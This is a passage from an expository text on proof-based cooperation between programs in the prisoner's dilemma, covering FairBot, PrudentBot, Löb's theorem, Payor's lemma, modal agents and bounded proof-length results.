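The derivation above uses only the fact that each program cooperates if a certain proof exists, without tracing either program's search for that proof. The self-reference in Ψ makes it unnecessary to follow the endless chain of one program proving what the other proves. People who predict defection are right that no finite proof can follow that chain, but they wrongly assume that a proof of cooperation has to. A simulator does have to follow it, because it can only determine what its opponent does by running it.

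For a similar reason, neither program has to move first. Whether PA proves a statement is a mathematical fact, like whether a number is prime, and does not depend on what either program has done. The proof of cooperation exists before either program starts to search, so each can find it without waiting for the other.

Two FairBots cannot both defect. FairBot cooperates if PA *proves* that the other player cooperates, so both could defect only if there were no proof that they cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that there is one. If FairBot's rule were instead "do what the other player does", mutual defection would be as consistent as mutual cooperation.

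Löb's argument does not work for defection. Let A now be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. PA would have to prove □¬A → ¬A, meaning that if there is a proof that FairBot defects, then it defects. But FairBot looks only for a proof of cooperation, and defects when there is none. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot's positive criterion for cooperating breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes.

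### Why a defector cannot exploit FairBot

FairBot is unexploitable if its formal system is sound. It cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and in a sound system that proof means the opponent does cooperate.

Consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose the FairBot mentioned above, whose system is consistent but has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, plays against a program that cooperates if PA has a proof of 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. PA has no such proof, so the program defects. But the axiom implies that PA does have one, so this FairBot quickly proves that its opponent will cooperate, and it cooperates and gets 0.

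Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium because FairBot cannot be exploited. If one designer replaces her FairBot with another program, the remaining FairBot will cooperate only if the new program does too, and she then still gets 2. If the remaining FairBot defects, she gets at most 1. Against CooperateBot, FairBot earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, a later variant, is designed to correct this.

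### Two kinder programs that defect on each other

CUPOD looks more cooperative than FairBot because it cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect two CUPODs to reach cooperation more easily than two FairBots. The regress argument seems to support this expectation. A proof of defection would need an infinite chain, so both searches should fail and both programs should cooperate by default.

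In fact, two CUPODs both defect. Let A now be the statement that the first CUPOD defects, and B the statement that the second does. Each program defects if there is a proof that the other defects, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B. The derivation for two FairBots started from these same two lines, so the same steps prove A and B here.

When CUPOD meets FairBot, CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome for large proof budgets but could not prove it. Exchanging the letters C and D in a program does not exchange them inside its proof checker, so the fact that the two programs look like mirror images does not prove that they take opposite actions. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a formal system in which the two actions are interchangeable. It has one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other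 for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot must be the one that defects, because no defector can exploit it.

The table shows what each pair does with a tiny proof budget, such as 10 characters, and with a large one.

| | Tiny budget | Large budget |
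|---|---|---|
| **FairBot and FairBot** | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (2, 2) |
| **CUPOD and CUPOD** | Both cooperate (2, 2) | Both defect (1, 1) |
| **FairBot and CUPOD** | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates (3, 0) | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates (3, 0) |

When two programs of the same design play each other, their default action decides the outcome only if their proof searches are too short to succeed. With longer searches, the outcome is whatever the programs try to prove, because each one acts on the proof in a way that makes it true. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore have her program search for a proof of cooperation and defect by default, even though that looks unfriendly.

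CUPODs defect against each other because they can analyse each other's code. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two institutions might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, though each would defect if it did predict one. Becoming transparent to each other could then set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. They advise institutions to adopt FairBot-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

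### An argument that two institutions could sign

The proof of Löb's theorem is short, but it leaves many people unsatisfied. Critch and colleagues admit that Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to anything the two programs do. They conjecture that one can prove the theorem without it, by constructing an entire proof that refers to itself:

1. This proof is a proof of P.
2. Therefore □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P.
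4. Therefore P.

They pose it as an open problem whether such a proof is possible. If it is, they think it would suggest a way for institutions to cooperate in a one-off dealing, which they present as a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions first adopt policies, staff and a culture that will lead them to cooperate once they know that the other side will. Representatives of each then inspect the other thoroughly and attach their findings to a document that both sign. The document argues roughly as follows:

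1. This document and the attached records amount to a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand it, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies are such that it cooperates on concluding that the other will.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The affidavit is openly circular, but Critch and colleagues defend it on the ground that some circular arguments about reasoners of this kind are valid. It is not a contract and contains no penalties. Most of the work happens before anyone signs, when the institutions change their policies and let inspectors in.

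The third step is the weak point. In the formal result, PA can prove from FairBot's code that a proof leads to cooperation. An inspector, however, has to judge from records and interviews whether an organisation would act on such a conclusion, and if the judgement is wrong for either side, the argument fails. The signatures don't make the policies more reliable. A similar document predicting defection would be just as valid for two institutions with CUPOD-like policies.

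### Payor's lemma

A different way to get a more transparent proof is to change the programs. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a 2023 forum post, Critch proves that a group of agents cooperates by using a lemma due to James Payor:

**If PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P.**

Let P be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. A companion post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets □P → P as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Under this interpretation, the lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The lemma's proof takes six lines.

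| Line | PA proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → (□P → P) | Ordinary logic | A group that cooperates is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □P → □(□P → P) | Necessitation and distribution | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□P → P) → P | The assumption of the lemma | Verified trustworthiness leads it to cooperate. |
| 4 | □P → P | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
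| 5 | □(□P → P) | Necessitation, from line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | P | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

The proof doesn't use Ψ, and every line is about the group's own cooperation. It also doesn't use internal necessitation, so it works even in the weakest of the standard logics of this type, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first has to prove Löb's theorem.

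To apply the lemma to three agents, Critch has each agent cooperate if its own formal system proves that the group is trustworthy. Here, "the group verifies" a statement if all three systems prove it. If all three prove that the group is trustworthy, all three agents cooperate, which is the assumption in line 3.

However, the shorter proof is for a different program. A FairBot's code directly gives □P → P, the assumption of Löb's theorem, while Payor's lemma assumes □(□P → P) → P. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) explains that the two assumptions are interchangeable for provability in PA, because □(□P → P) is equivalent to □P. But the proof of this equivalence uses Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma does not avoid the theorem for the original FairBot.

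Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) shows that only one of the two players needs a new design. It pairs an ordinary FairBot with a program that cooperates if it proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Let A be the statement that Payor's program cooperates, B the statement that FairBot does, and □A the statement that PA proves A. FairBot's code gives □A → B. By necessitation PA proves □(□A → B), which is the condition for Payor's program to cooperate, so A follows. By necessitation again PA proves □A, so B follows as well. This is perhaps the simplest explanation of how two agents that each wait for a proof can both cooperate. FairBot waits for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and Payor's program only has to verify that such a proof would be enough for FairBot to cooperate.

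Payor's program is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. PA can verify that the program found this proof and cooperated, so PA proves A and therefore □A. Together with □A → B, this gives a proof of B, and if PA is sound, the opponent cooperates.

The proof of cooperation does not use Löb's theorem, but the theorem is still needed to explain why a loophole that worried one reader of Critch's post is closed. The statement "if PA proves A, then B" is automatically true when PA does not prove A, so a program that could prove its own cooperation to be unprovable would cooperate with anyone, even DefectBot. Payor replied in the discussion below the post that this can never happen, because by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable.

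Payor was motivated partly by a philosophical objection that Löbian cooperation is a poor model of a decision. He wanted agents to work out how their actions affect their opponents, see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. His program comes closer to this, since it checks what the opponent would do if the opponent could tell that the program cooperates. But while writing up his constructions, he noticed that their main mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, and he showed that one of them can be used to prove it. Take a statement X equivalent to "PA proves that X implies P", and assume □P → P. If X holds, then PA proves both X and "X implies P", so it proves P, and by the assumption P is true. So X implies P, and because PA can carry out this reasoning itself, X holds, and hence P. In a later note, Payor wrote that he again thought his constructions rested on better foundations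 than Löb's theorem, though he could not yet explain why.

The difference between Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma may matter more for agents that assign probabilities instead of searching for proofs. Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P. *Comparing Payor and Löb* argues that nothing similar holds for probabilities, since an agent can be almost certain that its opinion of P is accurate while thinking P very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) proves a probabilistic version, although its author had not yet confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable.

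## Which proof-based agents cooperate with which, and is one of them best?

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues looked for an agent that takes the extra unit and still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. The agent they found, PrudentBot, cooperates if both of these statements are true and defects otherwise:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
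2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound, as it does for FairBot. The second tests whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, which never cooperates. CooperateBot fails this test because it always cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues defined a large class of agents, the modal agents, for which a short calculation gives the outcome of any match, so PrudentBot's matches don't each need a separate argument from Löb's theorem.

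### What a modal agent is

A modal agent is a program whose action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. The statements may be about what the opponent does against the agent itself, or about what it does against a fixed list of other modal agents, which serve as third parties. From here on, X(Z) is short for the statement that X cooperates with Z. If the third parties are Y₁ to Yₙ, a modal agent X follows a rule of the form

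X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

for every opponent Z. The formula φ may use "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and □, but every statement about the opponent must stand inside a □. "Cooperate if PA proves that Z cooperates" is therefore allowed, and "cooperate if Z cooperates" is not.

FairBot's rule is FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB). PrudentBot's rule is

PB(Z) ↔ □Z(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DB)),

where DB is DefectBot. The second half expresses provability in PA+1 by means of PA, since PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then this statement holds".

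An agent that consults no third party has rank 0, an agent that consults only rank-0 agents has rank 1, and so on. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot. An agent may consult only agents of lower rank, so no two agents can consult each other.

### Why every match has exactly one outcome

When two modal agents meet, each one's rule mentions the other's action, which gives a pair of simultaneous equations. Such equations can have several solutions or none, as "do what the other player does" showed, but the boxes in modal agents' rules prevent this. *A primer on provability logic* describes Gödel–Löb provability logic as ordinary propositional logic with an added operator, □, for "provable". By the modal fixed point theorem of this logic, if a statement's definition mentions the statement itself only inside boxes, the definition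 has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

The easiest way to find the solution is to follow the agents along a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement is true or false at each world, and ordinary logic holds within a world. One rule links the worlds:

**□A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world.**

No world lies below world 0, so □A is true there for every A, including ⊥. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA cannot rule out. Since ⊥ is false at world 0, □⊥ is false at world 1 and above, so PA is consistent there. PA+1 is consistent from world 2 on, PA+2 from world 3 on, and so forth. All these systems are in fact consistent, so the real outcome of a match is the value that stays the same from some world upward.

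The chain also shows how strong a system must be to prove the outcome. PA proves a statement about a match if the statement is true at every world, and PA+n proves it if the statement is true at world n and every world above. Logicians call such structures Kripke frames.

There is only one solution because each agent's rule mentions the opponent only inside boxes, so its action at a world depends only on lower worlds. The actions at world 0 therefore determine those at world 1, the actions at worlds 0 and 1 determine those at world 2, and so on.

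The calculation is also short. Once a boxed statement is false at some world, it is false at every higher world, so it can change only once. If no boxed statement changes from one world to the next, nothing changes after that. So for two agents whose rules involve ten different boxed statements in all, the values settle by world 10.

Here is the calculation for several matches. Each row shows what the first agent does, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

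| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |

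FairBot cooperates with its copy at world 0 because everything is provable there. At world 1, it has cooperated at every lower world, so its cooperation is again provable and it cooperates. The same reasoning applies at every higher world. Arbital's *Modal combat* gets the same result by solving FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB), whose solution is that FB(FB) is true.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's rule reduces to □⊥, which is true only at world 0, so FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove this but PA cannot, because FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects at every later world.

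PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot takes one world longer to settle. CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so the first half of PrudentBot's rule is always true. The second half is a box around the statement "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". CooperateBot never defects, so this statement is true only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. The box is therefore true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. This means that PrudentBot defects, and proving that it does requires PA+2.

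PrudentBot's second check on FairBot uses the row for FairBot against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world where PA is consistent, so it passes this check at every world. This leaves only the first check, so the equations are PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), the same as for two FairBots, and both agents cooperate at every world. PrudentBot passes its own second check in the same way, so it also cooperates with its copy.

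A computer can do all of this quickly, without searching for proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues published a Haskell program that does so, and it helped them find PrudentBot. In the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire recalls that he had already designed an agent called Masquerade, which had almost all the properties he wanted but did not cooperate with FairBot. The group found nothing better until two of its members, Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote the program.

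In 2026 A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in the proof language Lean. Duclaux and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own formalisation, which also tracks proof lengths.

### Why the second check needs a stronger system

Suppose PrudentBot ran both of its checks in PA. To pass the second check, an opponent would have to defect against DefectBot at every lower world, including world 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, because it has a "proof" there that DefectBot cooperates. This version of PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot from world 1 on. It would also defect against a copy of itself, which cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 for the same reason.

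FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. PA can't do this, since it would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, which rules out world 0.

Using PA+1 for both checks would not help. The new version would cooperate with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, but its check would exclude only world 0, so its copy would fail the check at world 1. The second check has to use a stronger system than the first. Barasz and colleagues add that using a much higher PA+n for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without loss of safety.

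A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an opponent for which the theory used in PrudentBot's second check matters. This agent, here called the □□ agent because its rule has two boxes where FairBot's has one, cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, and FairBot cooperates with it. But against DefectBot its rule becomes □□⊥, which is still true at world 1, so it fails PrudentBot's second check. PrudentBot and the □□ agent therefore defect against each other and earn 1 each. A PrudentBot that ran its second check in PA+2 would cooperate with the □□ agent, and both would earn 2.

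(A bounded PrudentBot can give its second check a larger proof budget instead of a stronger system. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, a large enough budget suffices to prove that a bounded search fails, but nobody knows whether a budget no larger than that of the failed search would do.)

### Modal agents respond to behaviour

Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. Such a comment cannot change how a modal agent treats its opponent. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that both take the same action against it, and they show that a modal agent always treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. This is because a modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's actions are provable, and replacing a statement with a provably equivalent one never changes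 what is provable. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a rewritten copy of itself differently from an exact one.

The equivalence has to be provable. FairBot and the □□ agent both cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects and cannot prove that the □□ agent does, so PrudentBot treats them differently.

Programs that look quite different can turn out to be the same agent. Payor's program cooperates if it proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". This condition mentions the program's own action, which the definition of a modal agent seems to exclude, but the mention is inside a box, so the fixed point theorem lets us remove it and get FairBot's rule.

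*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* analyzes agents of this kind using a chain of worlds, and that method shows why. Both programs cooperate at a world if the opponent cooperates at every lower world. At the first world where the opponent defects, "PA proves that I cooperate" is true, because Payor's program cooperates at every world below, but "my opponent cooperates" is false. The implication fails there, so Payor's program defects at every higher world, as FairBot does.

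*Is there only one FairBot?* points out this equivalence and asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with its copy is really FairBot. The □□ agent is a counterexample, but according to the comment that describes it, FairBot is the only such agent without nested boxes.

### Why PrudentBot has to consult DefectBot

PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, although DefectBot takes no part in the match. Barasz and colleagues proved that an agent without this kind of check, called a rank-0 agent, cannot both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does.

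To see why, let X be a rank-0 agent, meaning that its action depends only on what is provable about the statement "my opponent cooperates with me". Suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that X cooperates. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's opponent provably cooperates in both matches, X acts the same way in both, and so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

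Once X has decided to cooperate, FairBot and CooperateBot are equally certain to cooperate with it. They differ in what they would have done if X had defected, and X can detect this difference only by looking at how its opponent treats another agent.

The theorem allows a rank-0 agent to defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with its own copy. For example, an agent could cooperate if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates but PA does not. It defects against CooperateBot because PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Against its copy, it defects at world 0 and cooperates from world 1 on. The defection at world 0 prevents PA from proving that the copy cooperates, but world 0 does not affect what PA+1 can prove.

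*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that likewise uses a weak and a strong proof system and refers only to the match it is in. The author says this agent defects on CooperateBot and cooperates with some FairBots. If both searches are unlimited, the theorem implies that these do not include the FairBot that searches for proofs in PA.

### Three obstacles to a best agent

No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can single out any program by its text and defect against it. Modal agents ignore their opponents' text, so this argument does not rule out a best modal agent, perhaps PrudentBot. However, Barasz and colleagues describe three agents that make it hard even to define "best" among modal agents.

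TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and earns 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot do not, and earn 1. Nobody would design TrollBot to win a prisoner's dilemma, but it is a legitimate modal agent, and one can build a similar agent against any other. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, another modal agent can check what its opponent does against W, cooperate with X and defect against Y. Any agent can therefore score lower in one match because of what it does in another.

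JustBot is a problem even for the weaker standard that an agent make the right decision in every match, whether or not others punish it for some of those decisions. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Its code contains a copy of FairBot's code, and it doesn't check how the opponent treats JustBot itself. The best way to play against JustBot is therefore to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns 3.

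JustBot and FairBot both cooperate exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent, and every modal agent must treat them alike. An ordinary program can exploit JustBot by comparing source texts, so that it cooperates with FairBot and defects against JustBot, but no modal agent can do this.

A modal agent can also fail against WaitFairBot by not checking worlds far enough up the chain. There is one WaitFairBot for each number K. It defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. At each world above K, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower world numbered K or higher.

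Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every large enough K. They omit the proof because of its length, but the main idea is short. Suppose agent X defects against DefectBot from world n on, and choose K to be at least n. At every world below K, WaitFairBot acts as DefectBot does, both against X and against any third party that X's move depends on. X's move at world K depends only on those lower worlds, so X defects against WaitFairBot there, as it does against DefectBot. WaitFairBot cooperates above world K only if X cooperates at world K, so it defects at all of those worlds.

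CooperateBot does not have this problem and earns 2. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+5 would also cooperate successfully with WaitFairBot for K up to 4, but not for K = 5. A stronger proof system handles one opponent but still fails with another, just as every fixed proof budget fails against some contrarian program.

Cooperating by default with opponents that an agent cannot figure out would not solve this. A commenter on the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues gives the example of WaitDefectBot, which a given modal agent cannot tell apart from WaitFairBot, although it should cooperate with one and defect against the other. Cooperating by default would also encourage designers to write undecidable programs that defect.

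The table gives the standard payoffs for the agents discussed so far. Each figure is the payoff to the agent named at the top.

| Opponent | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **TrollBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **JustBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
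| **WaitFairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **□□ agent** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot except against the □□ agent, and CooperateBot does better than PrudentBot against three of the eight opponents. A designer should therefore choose an agent based on the opponents she expects. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and others respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This seems reasonable, but it is a guess about which opponents will appear, and Barasz and colleagues say they don't know how to make it precise.

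Some natural definition of optimality could still work. One possibility is to extend modal agents slightly to allow rules that refer to all agents at once. For example, an agent might cooperate if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that no agent can exploit its opponent.

Despite this, the cooperation between FairBot and PrudentBot is stable. Neither can be exploited, so no program earns more than 2 against either. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* observes that a FairBot and a PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching programs alone, and they can't both gain by switching together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation together.

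### Is it right to defect on CooperateBot?

The only argument for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot is that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Some readers may see FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, since FairBot does not exploit an agent that trusts it blindly. Barasz and colleagues reply that people are tempted to anthropomorphise CooperateBot, and that most things that fit its description are not agents in any ordinary sense.

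They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. He would normally stay at home to avoid infecting his friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put him in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't, whatever he does. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and the man would cooperate by going out and spreading it. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that because the virus hadn't mutated. In announcing the paper, LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks, saying that an agent doesn't owe them concessions for not falling on it.

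If the opponent's action does not depend on one's own, and the payoffs include everything one cares about, then defecting earns 3, cooperating earns 2, and there is no reason to cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues concede that the conclusion changes if either condition fails. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly might be worth negotiating with. And if someone cared about viruses as much as about his friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. They add that both considerations apply far more to people than to viruses. The argument therefore does not justify exploiting a trusting person whose welfare matters to us, because the payoffs in the table would then be wrong.

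PrudentBot also has practical drawbacks, even for a designer who cares only about her own payoff. It is harder to reason about than FairBot, since PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against it requires PA+2. PrudentBot also misses out on cooperation with the □□ agent, and loses as much there as it gains by defecting against a CooperateBot.

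Other agents may also defect against PrudentBot because it exploits CooperateBot. One such agent cooperates if PA proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This agent is unexploitable, and it cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot. It defects against PrudentBot, which then earns 1 instead of 2. Its rule is no more contrived than PrudentBot's, since each checks how the opponent treats one third party, and it is easier to imagine people wanting this rule than TrollBot's. FairBot is a better program to submit than PrudentBot if agents like this are common and CooperateBots are rare.

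## Do the results hold for agents with limited time and memory?

No computer could run FairBot or PrudentBot as Barasz and colleagues defined them, because each acts on whether a proof of any length exists. They expected this to be easy to fix. In 2014 they wrote that all their tools had "equivalently useful bounded versions" and that logicians already knew variants of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. With the right parameters, they added, all their theorems would hold for programs that always halt. They left the construction to the interested reader. In 2022, Critch and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear to them whether existing results in logic were enough for bounded versions of all the modal agents.

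Two bounded FairBots cooperate if their budget is large enough, but whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate can depend on an open question about the lengths of proofs.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem combines proofs and turns them into proofs about proofs, without limiting their length. But a program limited to proofs of k symbols needs the final proof to fit within that limit, so Critch reworked the argument to track proof length at every step. He counts characters instead of lines because even a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

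His argument requires four things of the formal system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg k is the logarithm of k to base 2, roughly the number of binary digits in k. In the usual notation of PA, a million is a 0 with a million S's in front of it. In binary it takes 20 digits.
- It allows abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear only once in a proof.
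- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E. E(n) is the cost of checking a proof inside the system.

The theorem is about statements P(k) that mention a number k, such as "two bounded FairBots with budget k cooperate". Its simplest version is:

**If the system proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k, then there is a threshold above which it proves P(k) for every k.**

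In both places, the system must have one proof that covers every k at once, which keeps the proofs for particular values of k short. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k only adds a few lines that contain k, which takes about lg k symbols. Raising the budget from a million to a billion makes it a thousand times larger but adds only about ten binary digits to each copy of k in the proof. Once k is large enough, the proof therefore fits within the budget.

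This proof follows the same steps as the one for unlimited agents. It uses two lengths, s and t, chosen so that s grows faster than lg k, t grows faster than the work needed to check a proof of s symbols, and k grows faster than t. If that work is proportional to the proof's length, s = √k and t = k^(3/4) meet these conditions. Every line below holds once k is large enough.

| Line | The system proves | Reason |
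|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛΨ(k) → P(k)) | Diagonal lemma, with one proof for every k |
| 2 | □ₛΨ(k) → (□ₜ□ₛΨ(k) → □ₖP(k)) | Joining proofs of s symbols, t symbols and a multiple of lg k symbols gives a proof shorter than k |
| 3 | □ₛΨ(k) → □ₜ□ₛΨ(k) | Checking a proof of s symbols takes fewer than t |
| 4 | □ₛΨ(k) → □ₖP(k) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ₖP(k) → P(k) | The assumption of the theorem |
| 6 | □ₛΨ(k) → P(k) | Lines 4 and 5 |
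| 7 | Ψ(k) | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □ₛΨ(k) | The proof of line 7 has a fixed length, and applying it to k costs a multiple of lg k, which is less than s |
| 9 | P(k) | Lines 6 and 8 |

Critch's full theorem also covers programs that stop searching before they reach k. The limit can be any computable function of k that grows faster than the work needed to check a proof of about lg k symbols.

Let P(k) be the statement that two bounded FairBots cooperate when both have budget k. If a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols exists, each program finds it and cooperates, so □ₖP(k) → P(k) follows from their code for every k. The theorem then implies that they cooperate at every budget above some threshold, but it does not give the threshold's value.

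### Opponents with different budgets

Two designers who have not consulted each other are unlikely to choose the same budget, and a large difference can prevent a program from verifying its opponent. A program with budget m has to write down a statement that includes its opponent's code, and that code contains the opponent's budget n. If n has more than m digits, the statement alone exceeds the program's budget.

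Critch solves this by letting a program search longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. If the opponent's code has ℓ characters, the program searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. Writing down a very large budget takes more characters, so this limit grows with the opponent's budget.

He calls a program G-fair if the formal system can prove that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with it. A FairBot with this limit on proof length is G-fair by design. CooperateBot is also G-fair, since it always cooperates. PrudentBot is not, because it can defect against an opponent whose cooperation it has proved.

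The robust cooperation theorem states that if G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair designs there is a threshold such that they cooperate with each other whenever both of their budgets exceed it. If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, 7ℓ² is fast enough, so an opponent with 1,000 characters of code adds seven million symbols to the search. The two programs can be in different languages and need not have anything in common except being G-fair.

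The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the statement "A and B cooperate with each other at all budgets above k". If this statement had a short proof, each program could substitute the two actual budgets and prove within its own limit that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, making the statement true.

The threshold depends on both designs, so a designer who knows only her own program can't tell from the theorem whether her budget is large enough for a stranger's program, even if she is sure that program is G-fair.

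### Replacing an assumption with a proof

The least secure of the four requirements concerns how much work it takes to check a proof. Critch thought it reasonable to expect this work to be proportional to the proof's length. One can encode a proof as a number without making it much longer, and checking a step mostly means comparing two strings. Critch and colleagues later assumed that the work is proportional, without proving it for any particular system.

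Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for a particular system, PA with one extra symbol for each action. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, their system can prove this fact in at most p(n) symbols, where p is a polynomial of degree 16. This is a much weaker bound than one proportional to n, but it is enough for the bounded Löb theorem if s is smaller, such as (lg k)² instead of √k. The sixteenth power of √k is k⁸, which is far more than k, while the sixteenth power of (lg k)² is (lg k)³², which eventually falls below k.

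"Eventually" here means once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, because only then does (lg k)³² stay below k. FairBots may not need a budget this large, since the polynomial is only an upper limit on the work needed for checking, and a tighter limit would give a smaller number. But with this limit, the theorem guarantees little about budgets that anyone could use.

The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so a sceptical reader only has to check that ten definitions, and the library of logic they build on, mean what they should.

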